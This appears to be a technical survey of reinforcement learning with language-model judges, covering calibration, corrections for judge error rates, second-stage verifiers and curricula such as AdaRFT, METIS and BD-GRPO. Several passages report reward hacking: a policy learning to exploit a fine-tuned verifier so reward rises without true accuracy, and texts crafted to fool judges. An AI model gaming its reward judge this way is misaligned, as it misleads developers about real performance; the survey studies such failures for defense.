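Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted α = 1.036 and β = −0.556 to 1,024 labeled answers from four other models and kept both values fixed during training. With these values, a raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 100 steps, changing only the reward. The ordinary judge was the same base model without the added layer, and its score came from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters.

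| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision model | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The decision model's result is impressive for a judge without reference answers, and the run with random rewards shows that training alone doesn't explain it. But the trial doesn't show that calibration caused the gain, because the ordinary judge received the same two-number adjustment and no run used the decision model without it. The two judges differed by 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1.

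During training, the decision model judged the policy's answers better than the ordinary judge did. The average gap between its scores and the share of correct answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. When only one answer in a group of eight was right, the decision model gave it the highest score 59% of the time, and the ordinary judge did so 52% of the time. This advantage could affect fewer than half of the updates, because in 57% of groups the answers were all right or all wrong.

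The calibration didn't hold on harder problems. In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained on the 1,758 problems that the policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. They suggest refitting the calibration's two numbers on about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems.

This experiment also included a rationale reward. The judge gave a probability for each step being the first wrong one, and the program used these to calculate the expected share of steps before the error. In a test of whether the judge found real errors, the policy restarted 800 failed solutions at the flagged step. It succeeded 13.3% of the time from just before the step and 6.9% from just after it. For steps chosen at random, the figures were 9.1% and 9.7%. Because an answer checker decided whether the restarts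 succeeded, this is better evidence about a judge of reasoning than agreement with another judge.

The policy reached 74.1% with the judge's rewards alone, 75.3% with the answer key, and 75.7% with the answer key plus partial credit for failed attempts. These differences are too small to rank the three.

Scoring took 146 seconds of each 340-second step in the main experiment and needed a second GPU. On hard problems, asking both questions about every answer lengthened the step from about 4 to 13.5 minutes. All the training results come from single runs. The judge was also about 15 times the size of the policy, so the results may not apply to a policy as strong as its judge.

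### Combining component scores outside the judge

A judge that gives one overall score must assess several qualities and decide how much each one counts. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* targets variation in this weighting, using the task of planning a trip for several people with conflicting wishes. In one example, changing only the order in which a plan discussed three travelers moved a judge's score from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10, even at temperature 0.

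Let u_i be how well a plan satisfies person i and w_i the intended weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The judge's estimate of u_i has an error δ_i, its implicit weight has an error η_i, and a further error ε affects the total:

$$\hat R = \sum_i (w_i+\eta_i)(u_i+\delta_i)+\varepsilon$$

If the errors average zero, the three kinds are independent, and the δ_i are independent of each other, the variance of the score is

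$$\text{Var}(\hat R) = \sum_i w_i^2\,\text{Var}(\delta_i) + \text{Var}\Big(\sum_i \eta_i u_i\Big) + \sum_i \text{Var}(\eta_i)\,\text{Var}(\delta_i) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

The first term is error in the component estimates, the second is error in the weights, and the third arises when both vary. If the weights are fixed, every η_i is zero and the second and third terms disappear.

Errors in the judge's weights distort a plan's score most when the plan serves some people much better than others. Suppose a plan satisfies one traveler at 0.9 and another at 0.3. With equal weights, the plan scores 0.60. If the judge instead uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the plan scores 0.66. If both travelers were at 0.6, the change in weights would have no effect.

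The method, DECOMPR, sets the weights before the judge receives any plan. A program rates how hard each person's requirements are to meet and gives more weight to people with harder requirements. The evaluator then scores the plan for each person separately, using tools to check facts, programs to check firm constraints, and a language model to judge softer preferences. The program then computes the weighted sum of the scores.

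To test consistency, the researchers rewrote plans without changing their content and measured how much one judge's scores varied. For plans of medium or high quality with eight travelers, the variance was 1.57 for a single overall score, 0.96 when the judge supplied both components and weights, and 0.75 with DECOMPR's fixed weights. Most of the improvement came from asking for components. With two travelers, a single overall score was the most consistent. Its variance was 0.45, compared with 0.64 for DECOMPR.

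Training a 30-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on DECOMPR's reward raised its group-utility score from 6.17 to 7.07, compared with 6.50 for a reward based on a single overall score. DECOMPR's was also the only reward that improved fairness between travelers. But besides having fixed weights, DECOMPR differed from the other rewards by checking facts with tools and deliberately favoring travelers who were hard to satisfy. No training run combined the same component scores with weights chosen by the judge, so the trial doesn't show how much fixing the weights contributed.

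This method requires a separate evaluation for each person. It is less useful for rubric rewards that add up yes/no verdicts with preset weights, because those already keep the weighting outside the judge. A developer still has to choose the weights, and a poor choice produces the same error on every call.

### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know a judge's false-positive rate a and false-negative rate b, they can adjust each right-or-wrong reward so that it is correct on average. The backward correction replaces the judge's reward r̃ with

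$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{J}, \qquad J = 1-a-b$$

For the MATH-500 judge described earlier, with a = 0.336 and b = 0.162, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. The average reward is then 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67 = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Individual rewards are still wrong as often as before, and their errors are larger and grow as J approaches zero.

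The correction subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, and standard GRPO cancels both steps when it standardizes the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be under a perfect judge. They calculate the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the amount that the judge's errors are expected to have added.

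They tested the method with scalar reward models, converting the scores to verdicts of right or wrong. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems, altered the numbers in half of the correct solutions, and counted the reward model's mistakes. On grade-school mathematics with Dr. GRPO, the correction improved all four combinations of policy and reward model, by 2.3 to 6.7 points. The largest gain, for Llama-3.2-1B, was from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

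One reason for caution is that when all problems share one pair of error rates, the correction under Dr. GRPO only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so developers might get similar gains by tuning those settings.

Second, the results appear to vary a good deal between runs. Under standard GRPO, adjusting the rewards without adjusting the standard deviation should change nothing, yet it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points with one reward model and raised it by 0.8 with the other. The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points over the uncorrected runs, which is less than that 3.7-point drop. In an experiment with artificial errors, Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.0% after correction and 65.7% with clean rewards. The correction can at best recover the clean signal, so something else must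 explain the extra 5.3 points.

A forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, b. One version multiplies the update from each accepted response by b and from each rejected one by b − 1. Right answers then receive an average weight of zero and wrong ones an average weight of −J, so the policy moves away from wrong answers. The correction doesn't divide by J, so the weights stay small even when the judge is poor.

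*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports trials of both corrections. The researchers estimated the false-negative rate during training by having a small verifier recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule had rejected. When the false negatives depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

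Both corrections assume that error rates depend only on whether a response is correct. Wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes violate this assumption, and Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed on them even with the true error rates. J is negative on problems with such keys and close to 1 on problems with correct keys, so an adjustment based on the average that reversed the direction of training on the first group would also reverse it on the second. According to Gupta and Joshi, only rechecking the labels worked.

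### Adding a model verifier after a rule

Some developers fix false negatives by checking rejected answers a second time. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models both judged 38.5% of them correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found one mistake. The most common cause of these false negatives was natural language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

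The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide whether an answer matches the reference. During training, the rule checks every answer first, and the model checks only those that the rule rejects. Let a₁ and b₁ be the rule's false-positive and false-negative rates, and a₂ and b₂ the model's rates on the answers that reach it. The combined rates are

$$a = a_1 + (1-a_1)\,a_2, \qquad b = b_1 b_2$$

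If a rule accepts no wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, J is 0.80. Adding a second check on the rejected answers, with a false-positive rate (a₂) of 5% and a false-negative rate (b₂) of 10%, lowers the overall false-negative rate to 2% but raises the false-positive rate to 5%, for a J of 0.93. If a₂ were 20%, J would be 0.78, slightly lower than with the rule alone. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the second check's false-positive rate, but Gupta and Joshi note that *TinyV* doesn't report this rate for its verifier.

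With this second check, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training steps took 6% longer. Xu and colleagues chose training problems on which the rule-based checker often failed, so the gain on an ordinary set would probably be smaller. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, which they built from problems with answers that are hard to check. Qwen2.5-7B gained 10 points on that benchmark and an average of 0.2 on the other three. The rule-based checker graded those three, so it may have missed some improvement in the kinds of answer it tends to reject.

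Even large improvements in a verifier's accuracy can have little effect on training. Gupta and Joshi report that *xVerify* (2025) was far more accurate than the rule-based checker Math-Verify at classifying answers, but using it to supply the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. One likely reason is that policies learn to avoid a rule's false negatives. In that work, they learned to put their answers in the box that Math-Verify expects. Theory also predicts that if the rule's remaining errors are random, a better verifier should mainly speed up learning.

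*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which Gupta and Joshi also summarize, reports a gain of 2.3 points from checking with a rule and then a model, though training took 25.7% longer. It also reports that a policy learned to exploit a verifier fine-tuned to write out its judgments. After about step 450, the policy's reward kept rising but its true accuracy did not. A second check can therefore remove false negatives that the policy would have learned to avoid and introduce false positives that it learns to trigger.

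### Untested errors and combinations

Researchers have tested most of these methods in training against only one kind of error. Voting reduces random variation, the gradient corrections assume fixed error rates, and *TinyV* recovers correct answers that a rule wrongly rejects. Gupta and Joshi found no method shown to handle all three of random errors, systematic errors and errors that a policy can exploit. They found only seven studies that tested defenses against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. Judge hardening, which retrains a judge on texts that fooled it, targets such errors, but new searches still find texts that fool the retrained judges.

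A method that reduces one kind of error can make another worse. Egashira and colleagues found that a damaging word did less harm when it earned a false reward 80% of the time than when it always earned one. If a judge wrongly accepts that word on 80% of independent calls, a majority vote of nine calls will accept it 98% of the time. Voting would make this judge more consistent but its error easier to exploit, and the change would look like an improvement in a trial that measured only consistency.

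## Why problem selection often uses answer correctness alone

Judge errors can also change which problems a policy trains on. Many training recipes include a curriculum, a rule that uses the policy's recent results to choose the next problems. If a judge supplies those results, its errors affect both the reward and the choice of problems. Many curricula measure only whether final answers are correct, which keeps judge errors out of the choice of problems. Many developers work on tasks that already have an answer checker, so avoiding judge noise isn't always the reason for this design.

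### What a curriculum measures

A curriculum for GRPO usually relies on the pass rate, the variance of the rewards within a group, or whether all responses in the group receive the same reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, the pass rate p determines the other two. The variance is p(1 − p), and the probability that G independent responses all receive the same reward is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight responses, that probability is under 1% at a pass rate of 50%, but 43% at 10% or 90%.

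In Koyluoglu (2026), *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Qwen3-1.7B before training got none or all of its eight answers right on 51.4% of 37,970 mathematics problems. Drawing problems at random would therefore waste about half of the generated answers on uniform groups, which give no signal.

Curricula use these statistics in different ways. In *InfiMed2*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model on eight answers per question and favored questions with three to five correct answers. They kept a smaller number of easy questions to help preserve what the model had already learned. In *CLPO*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) also have the policy rewrite problems. If at most two of eight answers are correct, the problem counts as hard, and the policy writes a simpler version. If three to five are correct, it counts as medium, and the policy rewords it for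 variety. Both methods measure difficulty by answer correctness and ignore the quality of the reasoning.

### The case for half-solved problems

Problems that the model solves half the time produce the largest updates. Under standard GRPO, the absolute values of the advantages in a group of G answers add up to 2Gσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. (Koyluoglu proves the same proportionality with a slightly different constant.) For a group of eight, the total is 8.0 with four right answers, 5.3 with one, and zero when the answers are all right or all wrong.

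Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, give a more theoretical argument. They consider the best policy that training could reach when it maximizes reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the initial policy. They measure how far the initial policy is from that optimum with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For right-or-wrong rewards, they state that

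$$D = \log\left(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\right)-\frac{p}{\beta} \;\ge\; \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

The right side is the variance of success divided by 2β², which is largest at a pass rate of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Bae and colleagues describe this as a lower bound on expected improvement, but strictly it concerns the distance between two policies.

The inequality isn't true in general. At p = 0.5 and β = 1, the left side is 0.120 and the right side is 0.125. The proof drops higher-order terms that are small only when β is large. With a weak penalty (small β), the exact formula favors harder problems. At β = 0.1, D is 4.3 for a problem with a 50% pass rate and 6.7 for one with a 10% pass rate.

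The effect of a single small update is a better reason to prefer problems the model solves about half the time. If an update multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^ε, the pass rate p rises by about εp(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. In the mean-field equation for a perfect judge, the pass rate also rises fastest at p = 1/2.

Bae and colleagues tested the preference by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems. In each step, they generated 16 answers per problem, discarded problems whose pass rates fell outside a chosen range, and continued until the batch was full.

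| Pass rates kept | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3% |
| Above 0% and below 100% | 27.3% |
| 10% to 90% | 28.4% |
| 20% to 80% | 29.8% |
| 30% to 70% | 30.1% |
| 40% to 60% | 29.9% |

Filters that removed only hard problems or only easy ones did worse than no filter. Removing only the problems with no right answers gave 24.9%, and removing only those with no wrong answers gave 24.2%. These problems provide no correctness signal, so the losses are unexpected and suggest that scores may vary by a point or two between runs. The gain from keeping problems in the 30% to 70% range is larger than this variation. A 7-billion-parameter model also improved with this range, from 39.6% to 41.8%.

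However, always choosing problems the policy solves about half the time may not be best. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) compared a fixed medium range of difficulty with a curriculum that moved to harder ranges as the policy improved. Over three runs on grade-school problems, the fixed range reached 64.5% accuracy. Moving one range harder raised accuracy to 65.9%, but moving one range further lowered it to 64.1%. Reward variance therefore helps identify which problems give a signal now, but it doesn't fully determine which ones lead to the best final policy.

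### How judge errors distort the pass rate

When a judge decides which answers are correct, the curriculum measures an apparent pass rate:

$$\tilde p = a + Jp$$

where a is the false-positive rate, as before. For the MATH-500 judge, with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, a problem that the policy never solves appears to have a pass rate of 34%. One that it always solves appears to have a pass rate of 84%.

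Suppose a curriculum accepts problems for which three to five of eight answers are correct, the range that Zhu and colleagues favored. If the judge's errors are independent, the curriculum accepts different problems with the following probabilities.

| True pass rate | Apparent pass rate | Chance of acceptance, perfect checker | Chance of acceptance, this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | 0% | 52% |
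| 10% | 39% | 4% | 61% |
| 50% | 59% | 71% | 65% |
| 90% | 79% | 4% | 23% |
| 100% | 84% | 0% | 13% |

The judge hardly changes the chance that the curriculum selects a half-solved problem. The damage comes from the unsolvable problems it also selects because of the judge's errors. In a pool of 40 unsolvable problems, 20 half-solved ones and 40 mastered ones, the curriculum would select about 14 problems with a perfect checker, all of them half-solved. With this judge, it would select about 39, and for two-thirds of them the answers would all be actually right or all actually wrong, so the reward signal would come entirely from the judge's errors.

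These mistakes also persist under the judge. An unsolvable problem still appears to have a pass rate of 34% at the next attempt, so the curriculum keeps it, whereas with an answer key a wrongly selected problem usually produces a uniform group at the next attempt and drops out. A rule that discards only uniform groups would be even less selective, and would keep about 96% of the groups from unsolvable problems and 76% of those from mastered ones.

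Ranking problems by variance has the same weakness. An unsolvable problem has an apparent variance of 0.336 × 0.664, or 0.22, compared with 0.24 for a half-solved one. Apparent variance is highest for problems with a true pass rate of about 33%, because their apparent pass rate is about 50%.

Judge errors harm problem selection less when they are correlated within a group of answers. Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between rule-based checkers' errors on answers in the same group. If the judge's errors were equally correlated, a standard model of correlated verdicts (the beta-binomial) gives a 19% chance of accepting an unsolvable problem, instead of 52% with independent errors. The chance falls because the judge would more often accept or reject all eight wrong answers together, and the curriculum discards such uniform groups.

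### Imprecise estimates and attempts to correct them

Even a perfect checker gives only a rough estimate of the pass rate from eight answers. At a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/8), or about 0.18. This is why the perfect checker in the table accepts only 71% of problems with that pass rate.

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, measured how many attempts it takes to get a stable estimate of a problem's pass rate. They had a model attempt each problem 128 times, then drew smaller samples from those attempts. Estimates from 64 attempts came within 5 percentage points of the full estimate more than 90% of the time, and estimates from 40 attempts did so about 80% of the time. These figures are averages over all problems, including very easy and very hard ones, whose pass rates are easier to estimate. For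 a problem the model solves half the time, an estimate from 64 independent attempts still has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

Developers who know the judge's error rates can apply the backward correction described earlier to the pass rate, which gives (p̃ − a)/J. But dividing by J increases the random error. For the MATH-500 judge and a problem the model solves half the time, the standard error with eight answers would rise to about 0.35, and it would take about 31 answers to match the precision a perfect checker gets with eight. The correction would also fail on problems where the judge's error rates differ from the average.

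Pooling problems reduces the random part of the error but not the bias. Koyluoglu's method, the Thompson-sampled curriculum, sorts problems into nine bins by how many of eight answers the untrained policy got right. For each bin, it estimates the standard deviation of rewards within a group and tracks the uncertainty of that estimate. To choose a problem, the program draws a random value from each bin's estimate and picks a problem from the bin with the highest value. It then updates that bin's estimate from the new rewards. The uncertainty of unused bins grows slowly, so the program eventually tries them again.

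Pooling is useful because the average problem appeared only 0.03 to 0.21 times in a 250-step run, too rarely to estimate separately. With exact answer matching, the method raised the best accuracy from 41.6% to 42.9%, compared with 37.5% before training. It also removed 55% to 96% of uniform groups without generating extra answers.

With the MATH-500 judge, though, the groups in a bin of unsolvable problems would have an average standard deviation of about 0.43, compared with 0.45 for a bin of half-solved problems. More groups would make both averages more precise, but the unsolvable bin would still look almost as useful as the half-solved one.

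### Graded scores

Judges that return graded scores cause a similar problem. A pass rate no longer exists, so curricula use the variance of the scores. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, show that this variance equals the mean squared advantage if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In their method, METIS, the policy predicts the variance of each candidate problem before attempting it, using recent problems and their variances as examples. The program trains on the problems with the highest predictions, then rewards the policy for accurate ones:

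$$R = 1-\big(4(\hat v - v)\big)^2$$

where v̂ is the predicted variance and v the variance that the group actually had. The policy here judges how useful a problem will be, not the quality of an answer. Zheng and colleagues report training up to 2.1 times as fast, with about 3.9% added to the time per step.

METIS works with any reward between 0 and 1, so it could use a judge's scores. But the observed variance would be V + τ², the variance of true quality plus the variance of the judge's noise. Suppose all the responses to one problem are equally good and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.15. The observed variance averages about 0.023. For another problem, quality has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the noise has one of 0.05, so the observed variance averages about 0.013. A curriculum based on variance would choose the first problem, even though the policy has nothing to learn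 from it. Under METIS, the policy would also learn to predict which problems make the judge inconsistent.

Bae and colleagues extend their theory to normally distributed graded rewards, for which the divergence is exactly the variance divided by 2β². They conclude that the sample variance reliably measures how much the policy can learn from a problem. This conclusion holds if each response has a fixed reward. With a noisy judge, the sample variance also includes random variation in the scores, which the policy can't learn from, so only V belongs in the formula. To estimate V, a developer would have to score some responses repeatedly and subtract the noise variance, as the screening test for the Thomson models does.

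### When the judge becomes more lenient

A curriculum that raises the difficulty as rewards rise can turn a judge's leniency into a feedback loop. Shi and colleagues' method, AdaRFT, gives every problem a difficulty score from 0 to 100 before training and keeps a target difficulty T. Each batch contains the problems closest to the target, which then moves according to the batch's average reward R̄:

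$$T' = \text{clip}\big(T + \eta\tanh(\alpha(\bar R - r^*)),\; d_{\min},\; d_{\max}\big)$$

The desired average reward r* is normally 0.5, so the problems become harder when the policy gets more than half its answers right and easier when it gets fewer than half right. The numbers η and α control how far and how sharply the target difficulty moves, and the clip keeps it within the available range.

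With a judge, the target settles where the apparent pass rate is 50%, so the true pass rate is

$$p = \frac{0.5-a}{J}$$

If the false-negative rate stays at 16.2%, a false-positive rate of 10% gives a true pass rate of 54%. The true pass rate falls to 33% when the false-positive rate is 33.6%, and to 13% when it is 45%. At a false-positive rate of 50%, a batch of entirely wrong answers earns the desired reward. Above 50%, the target difficulty keeps rising until it reaches the hardest problems available.

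A false-positive rate can rise this much. For the verifier described earlier, it rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as stronger models wrote the answers. The curriculum would count the extra reward as progress and choose harder problems. The policy would then give more wrong answers, so wrong answers that the judge accepted would make up a larger share of the reinforced answers. Training on them could make the policy better at producing them, which would raise the false-positive rate again.

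An overly strict judge causes the opposite failure. If it rejects more than half of right answers and nearly all wrong ones, the average reward stays below 0.5 and the target falls to the easiest problems. Shi and colleagues rewarded answers for correctness, so these are predictions about a judge-based version rather than results from their runs.

*AdaCuRL*, by Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), has a similar dependence. It sorts problems into buckets from easy to hard and adds the next bucket once a competence score is high enough. The score rises when average accuracy on the newest bucket exceeds 0.5. A lenient judge could therefore cause every bucket to be added before the policy had learned much from the first, although the method keeps training on earlier problems.

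### Filtering on correctness before calling the judge

Some developers use a judge's score in the reward but not in problem selection. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, describe such a design for EXTC, a system that classifies long documents and explains its decisions. A 4-billion-parameter policy first learns to imitate a larger model's reasoning, then trains with reinforcement learning. It predicts whether a contract supports a statement, whether reviewers' comments led to a paper's acceptance at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and whether a hospital will readmit a patient. A correct label earns +1 and a wrong one −1.

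Uniform groups are common in classification because there are only two or three possible labels. At the start of reinforcement learning, the policy gave eight answers to each training example.

| Task | All wrong | Mixed | All right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 5.3% | 18.8% | 75.8% |
| ICLR reviews | 8.6% | 21.9% | 69.5% |
| Hospital readmission | 14.6% | 28.5% | 57.0% |

Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, BD-GRPO, selects the mixed groups. For each batch of 16 examples, it draws 96 candidates, balanced across the possible labels, and samples eight answers to each. It discards the uniform groups and fills the batch from the rest. If a label has too few mixed groups, it fills the gap with random examples that have that label. On the ICLR reviews, about 21 of the 96 groups would be mixed at the start of training, so the oversampling is only just sufficient.

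By default, the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. In an optional version, GPT-4o-mini also rates how faithful the reasoning is to the input document, on a scale of 1 to 5. The score is the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability GPT-4o-mini assigns to each, so two responses almost never get exactly the same score.

If the program added this score to the correctness reward before filtering, nearly every group would have some variance and pass the filter. Only about 3.5 of the first 16 ICLR groups would then contain answers that differ in correctness. In the others, the judge's score alone would determine the advantages, and standard GRPO would amplify the noise in that score.

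BD-GRPO therefore works in this order:

1. The program filters the groups using correctness only.
2. The judge scores the responses in the groups that remain.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean from each kind of reward and divides by its standard deviation, separately for correctness and for the judge's score.
4. It adds the two results, with a weight of 0.2 on the judge's.

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{correct}} + 0.2\,A_i^{\text{judge}}$$

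Zhou and colleagues say they run the judge after the filter to keep groups without a correctness signal from passing the filter and diluting the signal, and to reduce the cost of the calls, which they estimate this order halves. The design also keeps the judge's errors out of the selection, though they don't present it as a defense against judge noise.

The number of judge calls is a concern well beyond this system, because selection requires many answers that are never used in an update. With 128 answers in each batch, the judge made 33,280 calls in a run of 260 steps. Scoring every candidate, six times as many answers, would have taken about 200,000 calls. Koyluoglu's initial sorting needs eight answers to each of 37,970 problems, or about 304,000 in total. A judge that marked each answer on ten criteria in separate calls would need about three million calls before training began.

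### What separate normalization does to judge noise

Step 3 follows a method called GDPO, which standardizes each reward within the group before combining them. This limits the judge's influence in groups where every answer has the same correctness reward, because standardizing the combined reward instead would cancel the weight on the judge's score. In the earlier example of eight correct answers with judge scores between 0.78 and 0.82, a weight of 0.2 would reduce the top response's advantage from 1.8 to 0.36. BD-GRPO normally discards such groups anyway.

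In mixed groups, separate normalization can increase the judge's influence. Zhou and colleagues consider it a benefit that the judge's contribution keeps the same scale however closely its scores cluster. But if those scores differ only by chance, normalization scales up the noise to match a real difference in quality. Adding the raw scores instead would give a difference of 0.02 almost no effect in a mixed group.

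A weight of 0.2 is also slightly too large to guarantee that every right answer gets a positive advantage. Suppose seven of eight answers are right. Each right answer has a correctness advantage of 1/√7, or 0.38. If the judge gives one of them a low score and all the others the same higher score, that answer's judge advantage is −√7, or −2.65. Its total is 0.38 − 0.2 × 2.65 = −0.15, so training discourages a right answer. In general, the weight w is safe if

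$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}} > w\sqrt{G-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w < \frac{1}{G-1}$$

For a group of eight, the limit is one seventh, or about 0.14. At 0.2, a reversal is possible only when exactly one answer in the group is right or exactly one is wrong.

### Results with and without the judge

The judge's reward improved the explanations more than the decisions. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, graded how well the trained policy's reasoning matched separate evidence, such as the official summary of a paper's reviews. The average grade rose from 3.44 to 3.72 out of 5 on the ICLR task, but only from 4.31 to 4.33 on hospital readmissions. Classification performance stayed about the same on both tasks. The grade was also higher on the contract task, but that run started from a differently trained model, which could also explain the difference.

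These results are more convincing than a rise in the training reward would be, because they come from a different judge with a different criterion. Still, each result comes from one run, and both judges are language models that could share preferences.

Correctness filtering brought small gains in classification, even though the version without the filter had three times as many training steps. The usual score, macro-F1, averages performance over the labels so that a common label doesn't dominate. It rose from 0.841 to 0.851 on contracts, from 0.817 to 0.825 on ICLR reviews, and from 0.645 to 0.652 on readmissions. The gain in speed was larger, with the filtered runs reaching their peak three to five times as fast.

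None of these runs used a judge's score to select groups, so they don't show how selection by correctness compares with selection by a judge. A direct comparison would train the same policy twice on the same combined reward and change only the score used to filter groups. It would also need an evaluation that doesn't depend on the training judge.

### What correctness-only selection gives up

Filtering on correctness discards groups in which all the answers are right but some rationales are much better than others. On the ICLR task, every answer was right in 69.5% of groups at the start. The policy could in principle learn from these groups through a rationale reward, and *Teach-to-Reason* got most of its improvement from uniform groups. Under BD-GRPO's filter, a developer could not use these groups to improve reasoning on problems the policy already solves.

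The value of uniform groups, where the answers are all correct or all wrong, depends on how reliably the judge can rank their rationales. One compromise would be to select mixed groups by correctness and reserve part of each batch for uniform groups whose rationales the judge clearly separates on repeated calls. This would require more judge calls, and it could still admit groups that the judge separates only because it consistently favors longer rationales.

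Correctness labels can contain judge errors too. For free-form answers, the outcome checker may be a language model, in which case selection by correctness has all the distortions in the table above. Rule-based checkers can cause similar problems. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, they rejected roughly half of the correct answers to general-science questions. A question that the policy always answers correctly could therefore appear half-solved and stay in the curriculum. If the checker rejected every answer of a certain form, the question would appear unsolvable instead.

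Answer keys can also depend partly on chance. A conference may reject a good paper, and a patient may return to the hospital for a reason no one could have predicted from the discharge summary. In these cases, a group of eight responses may all have wrong labels without being poorly reasoned, so the correctness filter can discard examples that would have been useful with a good judge of rationales.

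### Curricula for tasks without an answer key

Medical advice and creative writing often have no answer key, so a curriculum has to use graded scores or a fixed schedule. Koyluoglu tried the Thompson-sampled curriculum on a research-agent task with graded rewards and sorted questions into five bins by their average reward. The policy reached uniform sampling's final score with 45% as many generated answers. Selecting problems by graded scores can save computation, but how well this works with a noisy judge depends on how much of the variation in its scores reflects quality.

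*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) builds its curriculum by adding rubric criteria one at a time instead of selecting problems. A frozen copy of the initial policy compares the responses to a prompt in pairs under each active criterion, and a response's reward is its share of wins. Every 100 steps, the curriculum adds a new criterion, which receives half of the total weight, while the earlier ones share the other half equally. With four active criteria, for example, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6.

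The schedule depends on the number of steps, so a lenient judge can't speed it up. Win rates would also be a poor measure of difficulty, because if every comparison has one winner, the average win rate in a group is always 50%, whether the responses are all excellent or all poor. The variance of the win rates is somewhat more informative. In a group of eight, a judge that picked winners at random would produce an average variance of about 0.036, compared with 0.107 for a judge that ranked the responses consistently. A high variance suggests that the judge is consistent, but it could be consistently favoring the wrong quality.

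On a fiction-writing benchmark, the trained 4-billion-parameter policy won about 75% of comparisons with the untrained model by step 1,300. A policy trained with absolute scores on a fixed rubric leveled off at 55% to 65%. The two training setups differed in both the form of the verdict and the schedule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curriculum. In a separate evaluation, human readers preferred the trained policy's writing to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time, which makes it less likely that the policy had only learned to score well with its judge.
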